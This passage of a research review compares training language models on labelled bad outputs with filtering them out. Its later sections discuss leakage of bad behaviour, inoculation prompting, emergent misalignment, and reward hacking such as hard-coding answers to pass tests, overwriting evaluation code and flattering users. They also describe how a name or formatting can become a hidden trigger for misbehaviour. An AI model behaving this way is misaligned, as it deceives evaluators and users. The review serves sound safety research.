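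The choice of prefixes also matters when comparing critiques with labels. On Dolmino, critiques raised the average to 55.7%, 2.6 points higher than labels did. But Cui and colleagues chose from 50 critique prefixes, ranging from "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise" to "Poor quality content", and from only five labels. The ordinary model's average also rose, from 46.8% to 49.6%, when the critique prefixes were available. Compared with the ordinary model given the same choice of prefixes, IXT gained 6.1 points with critiques and 6.3 with labels. So these results don't show that the model learns more from written critiques than from one-word labels.

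### From one grade to hundreds of features

A single grade mixes correctness with style, length and subject. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the "good" and "bad" tokens of Korbak and colleagues to 844 labels for what a passage contains. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. Each training passage came with a list of features that were present and some that were absent. The researchers also spliced documents together to make earlier text a less reliable guide to what came next, so that the model would have to rely on the labels.

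One 3-billion-parameter model receives the labels through a separate channel that the text can't alter. It also predicts the features of the next passage, so it can write without labels from the user. To steer it, the user shifts these predictions towards a chosen concept. This steering was hard to undo. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning removed the concept in 2 of 37 cases, compared with 21 of 47 when the target was a model of similar size that had learned to follow the same requests in its prompt.

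This approach improves control but not general ability. The model's combined benchmark score was 0.317, slightly below the comparison model's 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to training on the same data nearly ten times. This repetition kept labelling to 5–10% of the compute budget. For a dataset used only once, they estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The ratio is high because the labelling model, with 4 billion parameters, is larger than the model being trained.

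### What IXT's filtering test leaves open

Cui and colleagues tested filtering by continuing to train the 7.5-billion-parameter model on Crane Math documents with only the top grade, the top two grades, or the top three. They made one, two, four or eight passes over each set of documents and compared the results by total compute. Adding the lower grades improved results on GSM8K and MATH, and the advantage grew with more compute. After about $10^{21}$ operations, further training on the top grade alone made the model worse, while the models trained on two or three grades kept improving.

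For a model of this size, $10^{21}$ operations is enough to train on about 22 billion tokens. Crane Math has only 5.9 billion, so by then the model had trained on the top-grade documents at least 3.7 times, and probably more. Cui and colleagues suggest that it overfitted. The test shows the danger of filtering so strictly that the good data run out. A developer with plenty of good text would not face this problem.

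The test doesn't show that labels made the lower-graded documents useful, because every model trained with labels. The run with only the top grade is effectively good-only filtering, since all its documents have the same label, but the runs with two or three grades have no unlabelled equivalent. The additional documents may have helped simply because they contained more mathematics. The test also included no bad documents, since its lowest grade was "medium".

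Lower-quality text can help pretraining even without quality labels. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on 670 million tokens of unlabeled, unfiltered web text with training on five filtered versions that kept 2.1% to 50.4% of it. They varied model size and the number of passes over the data, and measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections.

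Filtering worked better for small models and short training runs. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave the best results after enough training. Large models even benefited from added web pages whose words had been shuffled. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that not filtering could become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is a billion times the compute at which Cui and colleagues' top-grade run began to get worse.

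Labels did help on the full Crane Math collection, where the best labels beat ordinary training on all the documents by 8.2 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on MATH. A stronger comparison would be training without labels on only the top two or three grades of documents. If that worked just as well, the developer could leave out both the worst documents and the prefix.

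## Does learning from bad outputs beat discarding them?

Learning from bad outputs can beat discarding them, mainly when good outputs are scarce and the bad ones still contain competent work. When good outputs are plentiful, conditioning and filtering tend to score about the same, and filtering sometimes scores higher. The size of the advantage is hard to determine because most experiments changed several things at once. In the clearest experiment that separated these changes, most of the largest gain came from having more data and only a little from the labels.

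### What a fair test keeps equal

Suppose both methods start from the same 100 answers to the train question, 30 of them correct. Filtering keeps only those 30, so with equal numbers of passes, conditioning gets more than three times as much training. If filtering does worse, it may only be because its training stopped too soon.

The trainer can match the amount of training instead, by going over the 30 correct answers about 3.3 times for every pass over all 100. But the model learns less from each successive repeat. Eventually it starts memorising those answers, and it gets worse on new questions while still improving on the old ones. Cui and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting when training on top-grade documents alone began to harm their model. It is probably fairest to train with each method for as many passes as work best, use separate questions to decide when to stop, and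 report the compute.

A trainer who filters could also use the saved compute to sample more answers. A model with $N$ parameters is usually estimated to need about $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on one. If 30% of answers are correct and all have the same length, sampling 100 answers and training once on all of them takes about as much compute as sampling 210 and training once on the 63 correct ones. With the same compute, the trainer can therefore use either 30 correct and 70 wrong answers or 63 correct ones.

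More sampling doesn't help much when the remaining questions are too hard. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 attempt questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources. It solved 41% in the first round, and the second and third rounds added only 8 and 4 percentage points. They estimate that the total would probably not exceed 60%, however much they sampled.

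Any additional loss terms should also be the same for both methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has a good control, although it tests a different use of failures. After SFT, its models train for 300 more steps with an added term that makes bad actions less likely. The control gets 300 more steps of SFT without that term, so it sees just as much positive data.

The tester should also choose the label in the prompt and the filter's threshold using questions that don't count towards the reported scores.

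To learn why conditioning does better or worse than filtering, the trainer needs a third run that includes the bad outputs without labels. The difference between this run and the filtering run is the effect of the extra data, and the difference between this run and the conditioning run is the effect of the labels.

### Robots and video games

Chen and colleagues used Decision Transformer, which conditions on the total reward still to come, in all three runs. They compared it with plain imitation of all the recorded steps, and of only the best 10%, 25% or 40% ranked by episode return. The first row below averages eight datasets of simulated robot movement, where an expert scores 100. In the Atari games, a professional player scores 100.

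| | Decision Transformer | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | Everything, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot movement | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On robot movement tasks, training on only the best 10% of the data did as well as conditioning. It may have done slightly better, because the eight scores listed for Decision Transformer, the conditioning method, average 54.9, not the reported 56.1. Decision Transformer beat training on the best 10% on only three of the eight datasets.

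Filtering did badly on Atari, where the training set was 500,000 steps, 1% of a much larger record. The 10% filter kept 50,000 of them. Imitating all the data without labels beat every filter in all four games, so lack of data explains much of filtering's poor results. The labels also seem to have helped, since Decision Transformer beat unlabelled imitation in three games. The largest gain, in Breakout, is uncertain because scores varied widely across the three training runs.

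A third test suggests that filtering can work even when successes are scarce. The agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The training data came from random actions, which succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 attempts would contain about 31 successes. With 1,000 attempts, imitating only the successes gave a success rate of 69.9%, compared with 71.8% for Decision Transformer. With 10,000 attempts, the rates were 95.1% and 94.6%.

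Chen and colleagues point out that choosing the best percentage requires trying out the trained agents, which offline training is supposed to avoid. But conditioning has a similar problem. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) had to tune the target reward for each task. On one dataset that mixed behaviour from a mediocre agent and an expert one, asking for a return of 100 produced about 70, while asking for 110 produced 105. The trained agent could reproduce either kind of behaviour but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues conclude that conditioning appears to copy a subset of the data, much as filtering does, but without anyone selecting that subset explicitly.

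They also tuned their filtering baseline as thoroughly as their own method and tested both on more tasks. Filtering kept the top 10% of attempts, except in AntMaze, where it kept all successful attempts.

| | Everything, no labels | Filtering | Conditioned on reward | Conditioned on a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot movement | 39.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 | Not tested |
| Kitchen (a robot arm does several chores) | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
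| AntMaze (a four-legged robot crosses a maze) | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 53.5 |

Conditioning on reward scored lower than filtering in all three groups. In the medium and large mazes, it scored between 3.5 and 7.7, while filtering scored 28 to 42 and unlabelled imitation scored 0. The reward label had little effect there, and the agent mostly imitated failures.

Conditioning on a goal, such as a location in the maze, did better than filtering. As in hindsight relabelling, every attempt is a correct example of how to reach the places it reached. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because conditioning on goals requires the trainer to know what earns the reward, whereas filtering needs only the scores. A poor choice of filter also explains much of the kitchen result. In one of the three kitchen datasets, every demonstration completed all the chores, and keeping only a tenth of this small set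 cut the score from 65.0 to 4.0. On the other two datasets, conditioning on goals beat filtering by an average of only 2.9 points.

Emmons and colleagues found that conditioning generally needed larger networks than standard methods. This fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' argument that representing poor behaviour along with good takes more capacity. Neither set of experiments is much of a test of the effect of luck, because the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, as Paster and colleagues note.

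### Failed attempts by language agents

The most informative comparison for language models is in *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 attempted grade-school mathematics problems with a calculator, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on the attempts. As feedback, they prefixed each attempt with a request for a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers the question, depending on whether the attempt was right. When using the trained models, they always requested a correct solution. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

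| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Failures added, no labels | Failures added, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Training on labelled failures raised every average, by between 0.5 and 8.7 points. The middle column shows that unlabelled failures account for 7.5 of the 8.7 points in the first row. This gain shrinks as the model or the number of successes grows, and in the last row unlabelled failures lower the average. Labels add a steadier 1.2 to 2.5 points in every row.

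The success-only runs may have trained too little. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 64, so training on 2,000 successes alone took about 63 updates, while the 7B run with 10,000 added failures took 375. A run that repeated the 2,000 successes for 375 updates would show how much this difference matters, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

But more updates can't be the whole explanation, because the quality of the failures made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a fine-tuned 7B Llama model, labelled training did worse than training on successes alone, by 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and 6.2 points with 5,000. GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than the one being trained, and its failed attempts probably contained many good steps to imitate. A model may learn less from its own failures.

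The wording of the labels hardly mattered. Ordinary labels gave 63.6%, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" gave 63.3%, and two random strings gave 64.0%. The labels only had to distinguish the two kinds of attempt. In the ALT experiments, by contrast, phrases worked better than reward tokens, possibly because ALT had five levels of quality to distinguish instead of two.

Finer labels helped when there were more failures. On HotpotQA, with 500 successes and a single label for all failures, the score peaked at 500 failures and fell when another 500 were added. With separate labels for nearly correct and badly wrong answers, the score kept improving up to 1,000 failures.

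Even good failures are a poor substitute for successes when training a model to predict successful attempts. Wang and colleagues tested models on 100 successful attempts held out of training. A model trained on 500 successes and up to 12,000 failures predicted them clearly worse than one trained on 2,500 successes. Training on failures also increased tool-call mistakes, from 3.6% of calls for models trained on successes alone to 10.5% with unlabelled failures and 7.9% with labelled ones.

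The 2025 paper also compares other methods, with different training settings. On the same four tests, training with labelled failures averaged 55.9%, unlabelled failures 54.9%, PPO 51.1%, successes alone 51.0%, chain of hindsight 50.1% and DPO 49.6%. Chain of hindsight and DPO need both a good and a bad attempt at the same question, and such pairs are hard to collect when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

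More recent work examines which failures to use. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that training directly on incorrect reasoning can improve results on problems from outside the training domain, which again suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on labels. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. If this approach works well, a trainer should discard many failures even when using labels.

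### Making failures less likely

Reinforcement learning can also use bad outputs by directly lowering their probability. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. One run only reinforced correct answers, which amounts to online filtering, and another only penalised wrong ones.

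Suppose a model has written "it arrives at 16:" and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 for "15", 0.3 for "25", which is correct, and 0.1 for "35". If it writes "15", the penalty lowers that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $p(1-p)$, or 0.24, where $p$ is the token's probability. The penalty raises each alternative's score in proportion to $p$ times the alternative's own probability, which is 0.18 for "25" and 0.06 for "35". The correct token's score rises most because it was already the second most likely token. If the second most likely token had also been wrong, the penalty would have made that mistake more likely, and the model would have had to sample it and learn from it too.

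The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math found a correct answer in one attempt and in 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
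| Both, with a tenth of the weight on correct answers | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong answers worked about as well as reinforcing correct ones when the model had a single attempt at each problem, and better when it had many. Reinforcing correct answers made the model's answers less varied, until it could no longer solve some problems that it had sometimes solved before training. In theory, filtering with a reliable checker keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so this loss of variety is a side effect of inexact training. The differences on AIME come from only 30 problems, but MATH and a third benchmark show the same pattern over many attempts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising wrong answers suits models like Qwen, which already know the material well.

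Feedback conditioning makes a wrong answer, such as "16:15", more likely after the "bad" label and relies on the model not to give that answer after the "good" label. A penalty instead makes "16:15" less likely in response to the ordinary question, so the user needs no prefix and the model isn't trained to produce wrong answers. However, the penalty has almost no effect on outputs the model is already unlikely to produce. It therefore works best on fresh samples from the model itself, whereas labels can be added to text from any source.

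*NFT* (2025) adds wrong answers to supervised training and keeps the advantage of fresh samples, because the model trains online on its own answers. It did substantially better than supervised baselines and about as well as GRPO. This suggests that wrong answers are more useful than the results for conditioning alone indicate.

### Results across studies

The table shows conditioning's lead over filtering, so negative numbers mean filtering did better. The studies use different scales, so the sizes of their gaps aren't comparable.

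| Study and method | Filtering baseline | Conditioning's lead | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, reward tokens | Best fifth of outputs | More toxic than one filtered run, less toxic than another | The two filtered runs should have matched |
| OpenChat, labels for the source model | GPT-4 conversations only | +9.5 points | Filtering removed over 90% of the data |
| Dong and colleagues, several scores | Top-quality answers | −1.9 points | The filtered run also had labels |
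| Zhang and colleagues, relabelled instructions | Correct answers | +11.5 points | More data, and a contrastive loss that does less after filtering |
| Liu and colleagues, chain of hindsight | Preferred answers | +15.8 points in human preference for summaries | Paired answers and more predictions per pair |
| *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, chain of hindsight | Preferred replies | −3.8 points | A reward model judged the replies |
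| Luo and colleagues, critiques, offline | Correct answers | −1.6 points in mathematics, −1.1 in general reasoning | Conditioning also trained on a wrong answer to each question |
| Korbak and colleagues, pretraining labels | Documents with good average scores | Mixed | Labels on sentences, but filtering of whole documents |
| Cui and colleagues, pretraining labels | Top-grade documents | Positive after long training | Filtered documents repeated more, and every run had labels |
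| Zhong and colleagues, reward tokens before GRPO | Successes | +25.0 and +11.3 points | More fine-tuning data, and only 80 test tasks |
| Ding, failures marked as failures | Successes | −3.3 points | The marked data may have contained no successes |
| Chen and colleagues, target returns | Best 10% of steps | −0.6 points on robot movement, positive on Atari | Very little data in the Atari games |
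| Emmons and colleagues, target rewards | Top 10%, or all successes | −1.5 to −35.7 points | A filter that was too strict for one kitchen dataset |
| Wang and colleagues, labelled agent attempts | Successes | +0.5 to +8.7 points | Up to six times as many updates |

Conditioning tends to beat filtering by the most when filtering leaves little data, as with OpenChat and some of Zhang and colleagues' hardest tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the 7B model, conditioning's lead fell from 8.7 to 3.3 points as successes rose from 17% to 33% of the data. Filtering did better than conditioning in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where every question kept a correct answer.

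The number of good examples probably matters more than their share. About 31 successes were enough to teach an agent to fetch a key, even though they made up 3% of the data. Studies of language models rarely separate the effects of number and share, because removing successes from a fixed set lowers both. A trainer could separate them by doubling both the successes and the failures, which would raise the number of successes without changing their share.

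The evidence conflicts on whether larger models gain more from bad outputs. Chain of hindsight beat SFT only in Liu and colleagues' larger models, but Wang and colleagues' 13B model gained less from labelled failures than their 7B model did, perhaps because it needed less additional data. Neither study tested enough model sizes with enough repeated runs to settle the question.

None of these studies compares the two methods while varying only how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong on the 100 answers to the train question. It would label 27 correct answers and seven wrong ones "good", and both methods would learn from this mixture. Conditioning would also train on the three correct answers labelled "bad", but these make up a small part of that group, so there is no strong theoretical reason to expect judge noise to favour either method. A trainer could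 easily test this by flipping a known fraction of a reliable program's verdicts.

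## Does a label keep bad behaviour contained?

A label contains bad behaviour fairly well under ordinary prompts, but poorly under prompts that include the bad label or resemble it. Filtering out bad examples is safer for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. But for faults such as rudeness or flattery, filtering may leave the model less able to recognise what it should refuse. Neither method protects against a judge that approves bad outputs.

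### Three separate risks

Suppose a company trains a chat model on polite replies labelled "good" and abusive replies labelled "bad", then puts "good" in front of every conversation. If someone supplies the "bad" label instead, the model writes abuse, as it was trained to. The company can delete the label from users' messages, but if it publishes the model's weights, it can't stop people from using the label.

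The model may also produce abuse without being given the bad label. This is called leakage, and it can happen because the model uses nearly all the same parameters for both labels. In Korbak and colleagues' red-teaming, for example, labels made bad outputs less common but didn't prevent them.

The judge may also make mistakes. If it labels some abusive replies "good", the model learns to write abuse under the label that the company uses.

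If the model is trained only on good outputs, there is no bad label for anyone to supply. The model also gets no practice at abuse that could leak, beyond what it learned in pretraining. But filtering doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, and a model that has seen little abuse may be worse at recognising it.

### Harmfulness tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and inserted a special warning tag only in the unsafe passages. The tags were placed at random positions and made up 5% of the passage's length. Because the tag could appear anywhere in an unsafe passage, the model learned to predict it wherever text was turning harmful.

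During generation, a program called Safe Beam Search, rather than the prompt, steers the model away from harmful text. It extends several candidate continuations by one token each and checks how likely the model is to write the tag next. It discards the half for which the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable continuations from the rest. Because it only compares candidates with each other, some harmful ones will survive if they are all harmful. Anyone who runs the model with ordinary sampling also loses this protection.

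Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and combined the tags with other changes to the data. They rewrote unsafe passages as educational text, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and into lessons about why the content is harmful. After pretraining, they taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

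| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | 8.4% |

Filtering made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues argue that this is because a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. Before the mathematics training, harmful requests almost never succeeded against either the standard model or the one with all the safety measures. The table therefore mostly measures how well models keep refusing after later training, which is a narrower question than whether they can learn to refuse.

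When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. That model also had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text, refusals or lessons, so this result alone doesn't show that tags have to be present from the start. Compared with matching models without tags, late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points and early tags by about 12.

### Removing a capability

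Tagging harmful text leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep such knowledge out. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and aimed to remove it while preserving related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked each token in the pretraining data as medical or not. In one version, training ignored the loss on medical tokens. A stricter version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

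Filtering single tokens did less damage to other subjects than deleting whole documents, and it worked better in larger models. With 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

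If a model never learned something, no label can bring it out. Someone with the weights can still teach the model what it lacks, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments, teaching medicine to a model that had never learned it took 13 times as much text as teaching it to a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining.

Token filtering also didn't stop the model from learning to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained on placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general questions notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

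Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. A filtered model can recognise a medical question just by detecting unfamiliar words, but a toxic remark can consist entirely of familiar ones. In support of this, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

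How much is lost by filtering therefore depends on what the filter removes. A filter can delete most of the vocabulary and facts of a subject, but a rude reply uses the same words as a polite one. A wrong answer to the train question contains only ordinary words and numbers, so no filter could make a model unable to write "16:15".

### Asking for the bad trait during training

Filtering isn't practical when nearly every useful example also has the fault. In October 2025, two groups proposed inoculation prompting, which keeps such examples and puts an instruction to produce the fault in front of them. The trainer runs ordinary SFT on these examples, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used.

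The instruction works like the feedback prefix for a bad output, but users prompt the finished model with no prefix rather than a favourable one. The trainer also doesn't have to judge each output, because a trainer who knows what is wrong with a dataset can put the same instruction before every example in it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with a harmless trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other kinds of questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model never answered in Spanish without that instruction.

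Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Keeping only good examples would have left nothing to train on, but the model apparently learned syntax and how to follow instructions from these incorrect programs.

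The method can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut the rate of this behaviour from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

### Why would asking for a fault suppress it?

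Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the fault less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. SFT raises the score of the token that came next in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 ordinarily and 0.95 when told to. The instruction then reduces $1-p$ for the first update from 0.99 to 0.05, making that update about a twentieth as large.

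If this explanation is right, the instructions that work best should be the ones that already produce the fault before training. Wichers and colleagues checked this in five settings. In four, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the fault and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions elicited any cheating from the model before training, yet inoculation still worked, so reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation.

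*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. A model that already behaves well may therefore be harder to inoculate.

Part of the effect may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that removing it weakens the wanted traits as well as the unwanted ones. But in the study of three 6.9-billion-parameter models, instructions to show the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, so the meaning matters too.

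In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of one of the original projects suggested another possibility. The instruction may make the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training on them doesn't reinforce the tendency to cheat.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a related method that samples outputs under an instruction discouraging misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the instruction had permitted it. Unlike in hindsight relabelling, the new instruction deliberately doesn't fit the output, so the model learns to behave better than its instructions require. The method made models less likely to flatter users, write special-case code to pass faulty tests, and overwrite the code that evaluated them. It also reduced their tendency to score well on the evaluation criteria by writing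 worse chat replies.

### How far the trait leaks

A model still has the trait when the instruction is left out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. When the prompt included the training instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it.

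In several experiments, the trait also returned under harmless instructions that resembled the one used in training, and even under instructions with the opposite meaning. This happened less when a model trained on its own outputs. In the trivia experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under either kind of instruction.

Including reasoning in the training data also helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, adding the reasoning that led to each wrong answer cut its misalignment under the training instruction to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why inoculation worked better at Anthropic, where it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models trained on their own outputs, which included reasoning, and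 were tested without the training instruction.

In Zhang and colleagues' relabelling, "correct" and "wrong" are the only difference between two sentences, but the model trains on examples of both, so it has a chance to learn what the difference means. A model trained only with the instruction for the fault doesn't get that chance, so its leak under the opposite instruction doesn't necessarily mean that relabelling would leak too.

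In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on datasets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one and 5% had only the wanted trait. Ordinary inoculation put the same instruction before every example. Their alternative, stratified inoculation, gave the examples with only the wanted trait various other prompts, including some that forbade the unwanted trait, and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. Across six combinations of models and traits, the unwanted trait leaked much less under this method than under ordinary inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average.

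Filtering, which trained only on the clean 5%, preserved much less of the wanted trait than stratified inoculation did, and training longer on those few examples often spoiled the answers. But with 20 times as many clean examples, filtering leaked less than stratified inoculation. As with task performance, keeping bad outputs looks most useful when good ones are scarce.

Stratified inoculation doesn't stop a user from bringing out the trait by asking for it. In the main experiments of *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the English label back in produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time. Replacing the English label with a specially trained token kept the rate to 8% or less, although one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait. This favours reward tokens over plain-English labels, whose advantage is that the model already understands them.

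Even a special token may not contain the trait completely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that a model trained with such a token was also sensitive to ordinary words with meanings close to the token's, even when the prompt didn't include the token.

Inoculation can also suppress a fault without teaching the right behaviour. A model that stops agreeing with false claims should correct them, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely led models to do so. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply when asked to misbehave.

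### Good examples can strengthen the bad label

Contrast between clean and faulty examples helped Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce leakage. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrast can also strengthen the model's behaviour under the bad label.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that permitted it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When most of the cheating examples were replaced with good answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, misalignment under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%, even though the model had seen far fewer bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning.

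An experiment with a harmless trait produced a larger effect. A model told to speak German wrote lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added to the training data lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered that user in German up to 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect.

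They explain the result with a simple regression. In the original data, the task and the user's name always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Regularisation, which favours small changes to the model, leads it to connect the trait with the task. The added lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The share of the trait that appears when the name comes up in conversation is

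$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples with the trait, $n_c$ is the number without it, and $q$ measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how much evidence it takes to connect the trait with the task and with the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 examples with the trait give $L=0.03$ on their own. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples raises it to 0.76.

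The formula also shows why unrelated data shouldn't have this effect, since $q$ is then close to 0. When Clarke and colleagues used mathematics problems as the good examples in the cheating experiment, misalignment was only 6.0%.

Feedback conditioning trains on good and bad outputs for similar prompts, with a label that tells them apart, which is the structure that produced the strongest effects. Those effects are partly what a trainer who chose the label wants, because the bad behaviour becomes attached to the label and stays out of ordinary use. But the good data won't weaken the bad behaviour that someone could get by supplying the bad label.

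A greater danger is that a feature nobody chose could act as a label. If all the bad outputs came from one source with distinctive formatting, the model might behave badly whenever that formatting appeared. A trainer who tested the suspect data alone could conclude that it was harmless. Clarke and colleagues suggest making formats uniform before mixing sources, but they have not tested this.

Their evidence comes mostly from two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The misalignment figures are the highest rates from each training run, so they don't show how strong the effect usually is when training ends.

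### When the judge is wrong

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the two kinds of labelling error separately. Putting faulty outputs among the clean examples raised leakage substantially. Putting clean outputs under the instruction for the fault had little effect on leakage but made the instruction less effective at producing the fault. When half the outputs under that instruction were clean, the instruction produced the fault roughly half as strongly.

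A trainer should therefore keep the good label for outputs that the judge is confident are good and put doubtful ones under the bad label. Strict labelling wastes less data than strict filtering because the model can still learn from the doubtful outputs, which filtering would discard.

A stricter threshold can also compensate for an inaccurate filter. Rathi and Radford found that their results were very sensitive to label errors, but that even a poor classifier could work well if they lowered its threshold so that it removed more text. This also removed more harmless text, and the approach needed enough pretraining compute to work.

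Scattered mistakes are probably less dangerous than mistakes with something in common. Suppose the chat company's judge detects abuse well in English but misses most of it in Portuguese. Under either method, the model would train on abusive Portuguese replies as if they were good, alongside polite replies in every other language. This is the kind of contrast Clarke and colleagues studied, and the model might learn to be abusive only in Portuguese. An average error rate would hide the problem, so the company would need to check the judge's accuracy separately for each language.
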